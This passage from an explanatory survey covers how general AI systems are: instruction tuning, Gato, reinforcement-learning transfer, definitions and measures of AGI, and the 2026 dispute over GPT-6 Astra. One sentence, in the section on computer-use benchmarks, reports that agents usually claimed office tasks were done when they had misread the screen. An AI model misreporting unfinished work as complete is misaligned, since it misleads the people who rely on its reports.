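Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned a version on the same inputs and outputs without the instructions. It did much worse on the held-out tasks, so FLAN's gains did not come just from practising many tasks. But FLAN beat the original model on only three of seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference that amounted to finishing a piece of text. Instruction tuning improved held-out performance in models with 68 and 137 billion weights but worsened it in those with 8 billion or fewer. The team suggested that learning roughly 40 tasks might have used up the smaller models' capacity.

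*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) describes a similar experiment with T0, a model of 11 billion weights. Its developers left four kinds of task out of its training, including judging whether one sentence follows from another. On 11 datasets from those tasks, T0 did better than the model it was trained from on all of them and matched or beat GPT-3 on 9, despite being about 16 times smaller than GPT-3. T0 is not much larger than the 8-billion-weight model that instruction tuning had harmed, so the harm may have depended on the type of model and the choice of tasks as well as on size.

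### One set of weights for text, games and robots

DeepMind's Gato applied the same method to actions. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) turned all of Gato's data into tokens. They cut images into 16-by-16-pixel patches, represented button presses as whole numbers, and sorted continuous quantities, such as the forces at a robot's joints, into 1,024 bins. Gato then predicted the next token, and if that token stood for a button press, the surrounding software pressed the button.

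Gato had 1.2 billion weights and trained on text, captioned images and 604 control tasks. It learned to act by imitating recorded behavior, mostly that of specialist reinforcement learning agents, so it depended on narrow systems for much of its skill. It reached at least half the expert score on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. It could also caption photographs and stack blocks with a real robot arm about as well as a comparable specialist. It could hold a conversation, but its replies were often superficial or wrong.

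Gato reached the average human score in 23 Atari games. A network of the same size that the team trained on Atari alone reached it in 44. Atari supplied about a fifth of Gato's training data, so the gap may be due to less training on Atari as well as to interference from other tasks.

Reed and colleagues also tested whether the broad training helped with new tasks. They removed four tasks from the training data of a smaller Gato, then fine-tuned it on a few demonstrations of each. Pretraining on all the remaining data gave the best results on swinging up and balancing a pole and on a simulated assembly task. For collecting apples in a three-dimensional world, pretraining only on similar worlds worked just as well. For the Atari game Boxing, a network fine-tuned from random weights seemed to do better than any pretrained one. The team thought this was because the game looked too different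 from the other data.

The clearest benefit appeared on a real robot. In Gato's training data, robots stacked only red blocks on blue ones. After fine-tuning that included 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, Gato succeeded at the new task 60% of the time, while a network trained on it from scratch succeeded in 1 of 200 attempts. Gato's successor, *RoboCat* (2023), performed 141 variations of its training tasks with a single set of weights, across several simulated and real robot arms. DeepMind also fine-tuned it for a type of robot that was not in its training data.

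Robot researchers have since turned to reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) describes a way to measure whether training on more tasks helps a robot with unseen ones. A simulated robot picks up 18 kinds of household object, each in 55 or 56 scenes, and the researchers vary how many tasks it trains on and how different they are. Every task is still to grasp and lift an object, so the range is much narrower than Gato's.

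### Reasoning, tools and the computer screen

By 2026, developers were also training language models extensively with reinforcement learning. In a common method for mathematics, the model writes 16 solutions to a problem, including the intermediate steps, and a program checks the final answers. If 4 are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the other 12 receive 0, the average reward is 0.25. Training then makes each correct solution more likely in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each wrong one less likely in proportion to 0.25. Models trained this way often write long chains of reasoning in which they try an approach, check it and start again.

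Tools let a model do more than write. The model produces a request in a fixed format, such as a command to run some code or search the web. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. Computer use works the same way, except that the harness sends a picture of the screen and the model replies with a click or keystrokes. Most software has a screen interface, so a single agent can use it without a special connection to each program. OpenAI's Universe offered this interface in 2016, but its agents did not start with the knowledge of language needed to read a menu.

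Current models use this interface well. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Most errors came from misreading the screen, and the models usually reported the work as done anyway. Although the screen is the most widely available interface, the top models scored 2 to 3 points higher with code tools instead of the browser, at a half to a third of the cost.

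Scores are lower on OSWorld 2.0, which tests tasks with many steps in a full operating system. Cross (2026) reported in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* that Sai, an agent from Simular, scored 73% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.57%. GPT-6 Astra's score is almost the same as Sai's, and the difference means little because OpenAI's later figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 3 points higher than Cross's.

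Developers train agents in environments, which are simulated workplaces or programs with their own rules. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that a general agent needs to train in many different environments, because more tasks within one environment do not teach it to adapt to new rules. An agent that has practised a thousand tasks in one airline's booking system may have learned only how that system works.

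In *Agent-World* (2026), increasing the number of environments from 0 to 1,978 raised the average score on four tests of tool use from 18.4% to 38.5%. Web search improved especially quickly, from 7% to 47%. Most of the gains came before the 500th environment, and at the end the model still failed more than half of the tasks on average.

### Whether training in mathematics helps elsewhere

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether practice in mathematics improves a model's performance in other subjects, as it should if reasoning is a general skill. Many of the more than 20 publicly available reasoning models they evaluated had improved in mathematics but not elsewhere. Gains carried over better in models trained by reinforcement learning than in models trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy worked solutions.

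To isolate the effect of the training method, researchers trained the same model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems twice, once with reinforcement learning and once by having it copy a larger model's solutions. Reinforcement learning raised its score on a programming test from 29.7% to 40.6% and on difficult science questions from 42.6% to 57.7%, and left its instruction-following score almost unchanged at 70%. Copying raised the science score nearly as much, but lowered the programming score to 21.9% and the instruction-following score from 69.2% to 42.3%.

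Huan and colleagues summarised such results with a transferability index:

index = 100 × (average relative gain in other subjects) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

For other reasoning subjects, the reinforcement learning model scored 79.6. This figure depends heavily on a planning test on which the model improved from 10.7% to 65.4%, a relative gain of 511%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same untrained model scored 54.3% on the same test. With that starting score, the 79.6 would fall to about 14. The untrained model may have been able to plan all along but failed to answer in the format the earlier test required.

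Cheng and colleagues repeated the mathematics training on Qwen and on Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. These are some of their results, in per cent:

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Programming | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Planning | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Science | 42.2 | 46.4 | 36.7 | 32.5 |
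| Using software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Questions in a conversation | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Of the 14 tests outside mathematics, Qwen improved on 8 and Gemma on only 4. Scores for planning, science and tool use rose in one model and fell in the other, even though both trained on the same problems. Supervised fine-tuning was even worse for Gemma, whose scores fell on all 14 tests.

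Cheng and colleagues explain the mixture by supposing that a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out, and that reinforcement learning mainly changes how often it picks each strategy. For example, a model might use strategies A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 before mathematics training that rewards only A and B. In the team's mathematical model, C disappears and the other two keep their relative proportions, so A rises to 0.625 and B to 0.375. The model becomes more likely to choose the right strategy for a task that needs A. If a task can be solved by either B or C, the chance of choosing a suitable strategy falls from 0.5 to 0.375, and a task that needs C becomes impossible.

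Results from repeated attempts at the same problem were consistent with this account. Mathematics training raised Qwen's success on a 2024 mathematics competition from 16% to 33% with one attempt per problem. But with 1,024 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved 90% of the problems at least once, and the trained model only 83%. Training had made the model more reliable, but it had stopped finding some rare solutions. On a puzzle that the untrained model almost never solved in a single attempt, training instead raised success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

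Whether training on one subject helps with another also depends on the subjects. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) compared six subjects using 92,000 problems. Models improved at mathematics, programming and science, which are common in pretraining text, when trained on other subjects. They improved at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables only when trained on the same subject. In *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), Pang, Kong and colleagues trained two small models first on mathematics and then on a mixture of subjects. This produced consistent gains, and they found that both stages were necessary.

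### Interference in language models

Training a model on several subjects together can still make it worse at some of them than training on one subject alone. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) compared a 4-billion-weight Qwen model trained on four subjects at once with copies trained on one subject each. The joint model did clearly worse in mathematics, chat and instruction following, and slightly worse in programming. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found a result more favourable to joint training. It compared a model trained on several subjects with one trained only on mathematics, using 30 competition problems with 64 attempts at each. The broader model did better on 16 problems, worse on 11 and equally well on 3.

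*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) offers a mathematical reason why reinforcement learning should cause less interference than supervised fine-tuning, which copies solutions. In the earlier example with 16 solutions, the pushes add up to 4 × 0.75 − 12 × 0.25 = 0. The pushes on any feature that all 16 solutions share, such as being in English, therefore cancel out and do not change the weights. Supervised fine-tuning lacks this cancellation, so it makes larger changes that overlap more between tasks.

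Some conflict between tasks remains, and measurements of the whole network can miss it. Researchers often compare two tasks' updates by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the updates point the same way, −1 if they are opposed and 0 if they are unrelated. But if one task would change two weights by (1, 1) and another by (1, −1), the cosine is also 0, because the updates are the same for the first weight and opposite for the second. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) found a similar pattern in a real model, where updates for mathematics and question answering had a cosine close to 0 overall but consistently conflicted in some parts of the network and reinforced each other in others.

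The FLAN experiments suggest that interference is weaker in larger models. The Qwen and Gemma models in the reinforcement learning comparisons by Cheng and colleagues and in *One Step, One Lead* have less than a tenth as many weights as GPT-3, so these results may not carry over to the largest models.

### Whether the new tasks are really new

One objection is that broad training has only left fewer tasks unfamiliar, rather than teaching models to handle unfamiliar ones. There is good evidence for part of this. The T0 team pointed out that many websites consist of trivia questions and their answers, which are the kind of labelled examples a developer would once have collected by hand. FLAN's held-out tasks were absent from its fine-tuning, but its pretraining text could have included similar ones. Gato's broad training did not help it with a game that looked unlike its other data.

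In their work on GPT-3, Brown and colleagues acknowledged that a model given examples in its prompt might be doing anything from recognising a task it had learned in training to learning one from nothing. They thought the answer probably varied from task to task. The ability to translate must come from training, since a few dozen sentences are not enough to learn French. To look for real learning, they invented tasks that were unlikely to appear on the web, such as removing punctuation inserted between the letters of a word. GPT-3 did this correctly 8% of the time with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with many. The first example may mostly have shown the model what the task was, but the further improvement is harder to explain as recognition alone.

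GPT-3's developers also searched its training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test and found only 17. GPT-3 therefore could not have memorised most of the answers, and its mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a 1, suggested that it was attempting the calculation. But its accuracy dropped so steeply with longer numbers that it had clearly not learned a method of addition that works at any length. GPT-3 could do more than recall answers, since it applied a familiar skill to thousands of sums it had never seen, but this did not show that it could learn any new task. Later researchers designed unfamiliar puzzles to test that ability more directly.

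## The view that a general system is one that does many tasks well

One direct way to judge a system's generality is to give it many different tasks and see how many it does well. On this view, it doesn't matter how the system acquired its abilities. GPT-3's ability to translate French counts even though it learned the language from its training text. An employer can check whether a model drafts contracts, enters invoices and answers customers' questions, but nobody can look inside the model and observe its intelligence.

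Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, defend this approach against tests meant to measure intelligence itself. They point out that researchers have never agreed on what intelligence is, and that the models with the highest scores on such tests are not always the ones people prefer to use. They define generality as a model's expected performance across tasks:

generality = average of f(t), for tasks t drawn from Q

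Here f(t) is the model's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q is a probability distribution that sets how often each task comes up. The definition doesn't require a permanent list of tasks, so testers can add a new kind of work to Q if people start asking models for it. It also doesn't require a hidden quality that explains the scores.

### Arguments that language models are already general

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), AI researchers Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that ChatGPT and its rivals were the first real examples of AGI. They compared these models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945 that was slow and unreliable but is still recognised as the first general-purpose electronic one. They saw the models' invented court cases and arithmetic mistakes as flaws in a general system, not evidence that the system was narrow.

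Agüera y Arcas and Norvig listed five ways the models were general. The models could discuss any topic that people had written about online, perform many kinds of task, handle images as well as text, converse in dozens of languages, and follow instructions for new tasks. The argument depends mostly on the last ability. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig count a system as narrow if its developers chose all its tasks in advance, however many there are. By that standard IMPALA was narrow, even though one network played 57 Atari games. A language model is different because a user can describe a task that its developers never imagined.

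Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also claimed that the models performed competently at "pretty much any information task" that people can do, provided it can be put into words and scored. This was too strong for 2023, given the arithmetic mistakes they mention themselves. They were more careful about exams, noting that a person who passes a law exam can usually do many related things the exam didn't cover, but a model trained on that type of question may not be able to. They accepted that the models of the time were not qualified to work as lawyers or doctors.

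In September 2026, Agüera y Arcas repeated his case in an interview for Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He said people now often use "AGI" to mean superhuman intelligence, but that the first large language models were already general even though they were barely articulate.

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues went further in a comment that Nature published in February 2026, arguing that language models had reached the general intelligence of individual people. According to Erika Johnson's report on the comment for the University of California, they require breadth, meaning abilities in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. They do not require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no person has either.

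Chen and colleagues sorted the evidence for general intelligence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation, and the next is expert work, such as winning gold medals at academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They concluded that the leading models had reached the first two tiers, and that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

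Chen and colleagues use a common definition of general intelligence: the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, where philosophers raised several objections, Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues later call it an "anthropocentric bias" to require tasks that involve a body. But a definition that refers to human tasks is already anthropocentric, so they need some other reason for leaving those tasks out.

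Ned Block objected to inferring intelligence from performance alone. He imagined a table that stores a suitable reply to everything a person could type. It would pass any written test, yet it would have no intelligence of its own. The table would be larger than the visible universe, but Block's point is about what "intelligence" means. Someone who cares only about breadth can accept this and reply that the table would still perform the tasks.

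The practical side of Maudlin's argument is harder to answer. Nobody can test a system on every task, so testers have to infer how it will do on the rest. When they test a person, they can rely on long experience of which human abilities tend to occur together. They have much less experience with language models, which acquire their abilities very differently from people.

### Scoring systems against human abilities

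In *Position* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a framework called Levels of AGI to make claims about AGI more precise. It grades a system's performance separately from its breadth. Performance levels run from "emerging", about as good as an unskilled person, through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman", and each can apply to a narrow or a general system. AlphaGo ranks high among narrow systems, while the ChatGPT of 2023 was general but only emerging. The framework replaces the question of whether a system is AGI with two others, how many tasks it does and how well, but it does not supply a set of tasks for answering them.

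Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, supplied one. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on mental tests, because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. (The AI researcher Yann LeCun denies that humans are an example of it.) Each of ten abilities is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. These are the scores for two OpenAI models:

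| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The tests are often easy for people. In one, the system must recall the gist of a story it heard earlier, and in another, it must work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on its guesses. Neither model earned any points for storing new long-term memories, because neither could reliably retain what it learned from recent experience. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical skills, and they warn that the score does not directly predict how many jobs a system could automate. As of August 2026, their project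 page still gave scores for only these two models.

DeepMind's 2026 framework, by Burnell and colleagues, also has ten parts, but different ones: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (awareness and control of one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They would then report the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty, without combining the results into a total that could hide a serious weakness.

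A system that beats the median person on all ten faculties would be above average overall. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would do this (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001). The true share is larger because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but it is still well below half. Burnell and colleagues have so far profiled only imaginary systems. They report a lack of good tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

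### How an average can hide a missing ability

Hendrycks and colleagues add up their ten scores, so a strength in one ability can make up for a weakness in another. Suppose a system scores 90 out of 100 on nine abilities and 1 on the tenth. Its ordinary, or arithmetic, mean is

(9 × 90 + 1) / 10 = 81.1

The geometric mean instead multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root:

(90⁹ × 1)^(1/10) ≈ 57.4

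A system that scored 81.1 on every ability would have an arithmetic mean and a geometric mean of 81.1. The uneven system has the same arithmetic mean, but its geometric mean is about 24 points lower.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that an AI without long-term memory should not count as general, however high its average. Human abilities depend on one another, and reasoning, for example, needs working memory. But he does not want to choose one type of mean, so he uses a formula that covers a whole range of them:

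M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

The scores are s₁ to s₁₀, and p sets how much strengths can compensate for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more heavily and would be 9.1 in the example. Fourati's coherence-based measure is the average of M(p) as p runs from −1 to 1. For the uneven system above, it is about 51.

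Fourati used scores that give GPT-5 a total of 58 instead of 57. On the coherence-based measure, GPT-5's result fell from 58 to 24 and GPT-4's from 27 to 7. GPT-5's geometric mean was 16, but this figure depends partly on how Fourati handled zeros. One of GPT-5's scores is 0, which makes its true geometric mean 0, so Fourati replaced zeros with the equivalent of 0.0001 on a scale of 100. Replacing them with 1, which is still a very poor score, would have given GPT-5 a geometric mean of about 39.

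Fourati also calculated what would happen if a future model scored 30 out of 100 for storing memories and otherwise matched GPT-5. The arithmetic mean would rise by only 3 points, but the geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55. Using the geometric mean assumes that a little long-term memory makes a system that much more useful, and it describes progress better only if that is true.

### Measuring evenness across levels of difficulty

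An average also conceals whether a system fails at hard problems or at easy ones. In 2021 the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and his co-workers proposed a measure of generality that takes this into account, and Dhar and colleagues endorse the idea. It requires a numerical difficulty, h, for every problem. Testers plot ψ(h), the share of problems of difficulty h that the system solves, and then calculate:

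- capability, C = the area under the curve
- H = the average difficulty of the problems solved
- spread, S = √(C × (2H − C))
- generality = 1/S

An agent that solves every problem up to difficulty 5 and none harder has a curve with a height of 1 and a width of 5, so C = 5. The difficulties of the problems it solves are evenly distributed between 0 and 5, so H = 2.5. The agent's spread is √(5 × (5 − 5)) = 0, which makes its generality infinite.

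Another agent solves half of the problems at every difficulty up to 10. Its curve has a height of 0.5 and a width of 10, so C is again 5. H is now 5, so the spread is √(5 × (10 − 5)) = 5 and the generality is 1/5 = 0.2. The two agents are equally capable, but only the one with infinite generality solves every problem easier than the hardest one it can solve. An agent that solves everything between difficulties 5 and 10 but nothing easier is even less general, with a spread of √(5 × 10) ≈ 7.1 and a generality of 0.14.

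Dhar and colleagues use a different formula for the spread:

S² = the area under (h − H)² × ψ(h)

Under this version, an agent can count as less general because it solves more problems. An agent that solves every problem up to difficulty 10 has a spread of 9.1, while one that solves only half of them has a spread of 6.5 and so counts as more general. The 2021 formula avoids this by giving the first agent a spread of zero.

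Either formula needs a scale of difficulty, which testers could base on the number of steps in a problem or on how many people solve it. These scales may give different results for machines. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for most people but trivial for a calculator, and many people find it easier to recognise a friend's voice than to prove a theorem. A system's performance can therefore look very uneven on a human scale of difficulty and much less so on one based on computation.

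### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI and that people might come to see this model as AGI's arrival (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). A few days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Both men had a commercial interest in the claim, as OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. Huang had also declared the arrival of AGI once before that year, as TechSpot noted in its headline, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

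The AGI Society, a research organisation, responded by comparing Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed since Turing's time. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, test or threshold, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. Astra's results were strong but uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These figures don't show which skills fall short of human level, because some benchmarks are much harder than others. Astra had not yet been tested directly on some of the abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence.

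The AGI Society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. Within days of Brockman's statement, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it, so the proof is better evidence of what OpenAI can build than of Astra's abilities.

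Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had also rejected the 2023 claim that AGI had arrived, was impressed by Astra but not convinced. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he expected it to do best on tasks where a program can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended work. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had earlier chosen ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. As far as Marcus knew on the day of Astra's release, no AI had succeeded at any of them.

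Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026) that he would be very surprised if Astra could do every trivial thing that an eight-year-old can. In terms of the 2021 measure, he was predicting a large spread. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra only did faster what he could already do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult, so a system could meet it without doing anything Goertzel can't.

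People in this dispute often agreed about what Astra could do but applied different standards. By Agüera y Arcas's standard, Astra is general, but so were the chatbots of 2023, so its release did not begin a new era. Failing at something an eight-year-old can do would matter if AGI must match every human ability, but it would matter much less under Morris and colleagues' definition, which requires human-level performance at only most tasks. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, whether Astra qualifies depends on its scores on tests that include storing long-term memories, and nobody has published a full set of those scores. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

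### Who chooses the tasks

Any measure of breadth depends on which tasks the testers include and how much each one counts. Suppose a model scores 0.9 on writing and 0.2 on finding its way around a building. If writing makes up nine tenths of Q, in Dhar and colleagues' notation, the model's generality is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. If the two tasks are equally common, it falls to 0.55. A publisher could reasonably use the first set of weights and a delivery company the second.

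The geometric mean, which is designed to expose gaps, also depends heavily on how testers group abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues score the storage and retrieval of long-term memories separately, while Burnell and colleagues treat them as parts of a single faculty. Averaging the two memory scores in the table above into one raises GPT-5's arithmetic mean only from 57 to 61, but it raises the geometric mean from 0 to 54 because it removes the only zero.

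OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", rather than by a list of mental abilities. This definition suits employers, but it requires autonomy, so a model that only answered questions could never qualify. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age that the economic value of work depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward. A change in the labour market could therefore make an unchanged system count as AGI, or stop it from counting.

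A long list of tasks is not necessarily varied. If each sum of two two-digit numbers counts as a task, there are 90 × 90 = 8,100 of them, and a pocket calculator can do them all. The 2021 measure has the same weakness. If testers gave AlphaGo only Go positions, and it solved nearly all of them up to some level of difficulty, it would appear almost perfectly general.

A list of tasks that a system does well is much better evidence of generality if the tasks are varied. Dhar and colleagues argue from learning theory that testing a model on n tasks instead of one tightens the bound on its error across related tasks by a factor of about √n, so 100 tasks would give a bound ten times as tight. This argument holds only if future tasks come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and it is less reliable if developers train their models for the tests, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig warned about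 exams.

Their argument rests on more than a list. They called in-context learning an "especially meaningful meta-task" because it lets a model attempt anything a user can describe. This strengthens their position but also moves it somewhat closer to the view that generality is the ability to learn.

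## The view that a general system is one that learns new tasks efficiently

A system's success at some tasks is weak evidence that it can do others. Some researchers therefore judge generality by how much practice a system needs to learn a new task. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) makes the fullest case for this view. A person has to learn chess to play it well, and someone who can learn chess can usually learn many other things. But a machine may play equally well using a method that doesn't help it with any other task.

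According to Chollet, developers can "buy" skill in two ways. They can write the solution in by hand, as IBM's engineers largely did with Deep Blue, or they can supply more training data. For example, a program could store millions of situations from a video game with a good move for each, then copy the move from the stored situation most similar to the current one. With enough data it could master almost any game, but it would be no better prepared for the next. OpenAI Five trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players at the video game Dota 2, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its release to the public, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

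Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when people only want the task done. A company that needs a chess program has no reason to care whether the program could learn draughts.

### Universal intelligence

An earlier definition also gave learning a central place. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned this into a formula:

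Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. The sum includes every environment whose behaviour a computer program could generate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, which is never more than 1.
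- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit.

If an agent's expected reward in a 10-bit environment is 0.8, that environment adds 0.8/1,024 ≈ 0.0008 to the agent's score. The same expected reward in a 13-bit environment adds an eighth as much.

The formula resembles the average that Dhar and colleagues use, with 2^(−K(μ)) in place of their distribution of tasks. But here the agent doesn't know at first which environment it is in and has to find out by acting. It also has to learn quickly, because the total reward is at most 1 and so cannot keep arriving at the same rate forever. Suppose the right button gives a reward of 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. An agent that misses the button in the first five rounds can collect only 1/32 of the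 total.

The weights cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favoured simple ones because they considered a preference for simple explanations part of intelligence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that tries simple patterns first will do better on average under these weights.

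Deep Blue scores very low because it plays only chess, which is complex enough to have a small weight. Legg and Hutter argued that it would score below a very basic learner that records which actions have brought reward after each observation and usually repeats the best one.

### Why nobody can calculate the score

No program can compute K for every environment. Confirming that a description is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify them all. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the definition is unsuitable for testing real agents directly, and they proposed an approximation.

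K also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. A game that takes 1,000 bits to describe on one machine might take five on another with a built-in instruction for it. Legg and Hutter replied that changing machines alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for reasonable machines. But K is an exponent in the formula, so a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

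Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of reference machine can largely determine an agent's score. For example, an environment might give the maximum reward forever to an agent that goes left at the start and nothing to one that goes right. One can choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. Every agent that goes left then scores above 0.999 and every agent that goes right scores below 0.001, whatever else they can do. With another choice of machine, an agent that does nothing is almost the most intelligent one possible. Leike and Hutter regarded such machines as unnatural but knew of no satisfactory definition of a natural one, and concluded that the score is subjective.

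Another difficulty, according to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), is that the score depends almost completely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost every environment is more complex than that. In ordinary computer text, 100 bits is about 12 characters.

An agent could also score well on the measure without learning anything. Leike and Hutter pointed out that it could memorise, in a large enough table, what the best possible agent would do in the opening steps, since rewards far in the future add very little to the score.

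### Chollet's definition

Chollet tried to close this loophole by counting what a system was given as well as what it can do. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. In outline, each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Chollet separates the learner, which can be intelligent, from the skill program it produces, which only has skill. During training, the learner receives situations, responds to them, gets feedback and updates its internal state. It then outputs a skill program, which responds to new situations without the learner's help. AlphaZero's training procedure is a learner in this sense, and the network that plays chess is a skill program.

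The formula measures priors, experience and difficulty as amounts of information. Let S be the shortest program that performs the task well enough, and H(S) its length in bits. H(S | x) is the number of bits still needed to write S if one already has x. The three quantities are then:

- Priors, P = (H(S) − H(S | starting system)) / H(S). This is the share of the solution that the learner contains before it begins.
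- Experience, E. At each step of training, one counts the bits of S that the new data could supply and the learner still lacks. E is the total over all steps, divided by H(S).
- Generalisation difficulty, GD = H(S | starting system, simplest training solution) / H(S). The simplest training solution is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations. GD is the share of S that is still missing when one has both that program and the starting system. (Chollet's verbal definition calls it the share that is explained, but his formula gives the share that is not.)

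Generalization difficulty (GD) is high when the simplest rule that fits the training examples fails on new ones. Suppose a learner sees that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule is that negative numbers are "false" and positive numbers are "true". That rule fails if the next case is −0.1 and the right answer is "true". A program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would answer correctly, but it takes more bits to write down.

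### Two learners with equal skill

The solution to a hypothetical task is 1,000 bits long. Two learners both start with 200 of those bits, so P = 0.2 for each. A course of ten lessons contains the other 800 bits, 80 per lesson. The simplest program that performs perfectly in the lessons lacks 500 bits needed in new situations, so GD = 0.5.

The fast learner absorbs each lesson completely the first time. Its experience is 10 × 80 = 800 bits, so E = 0.8.

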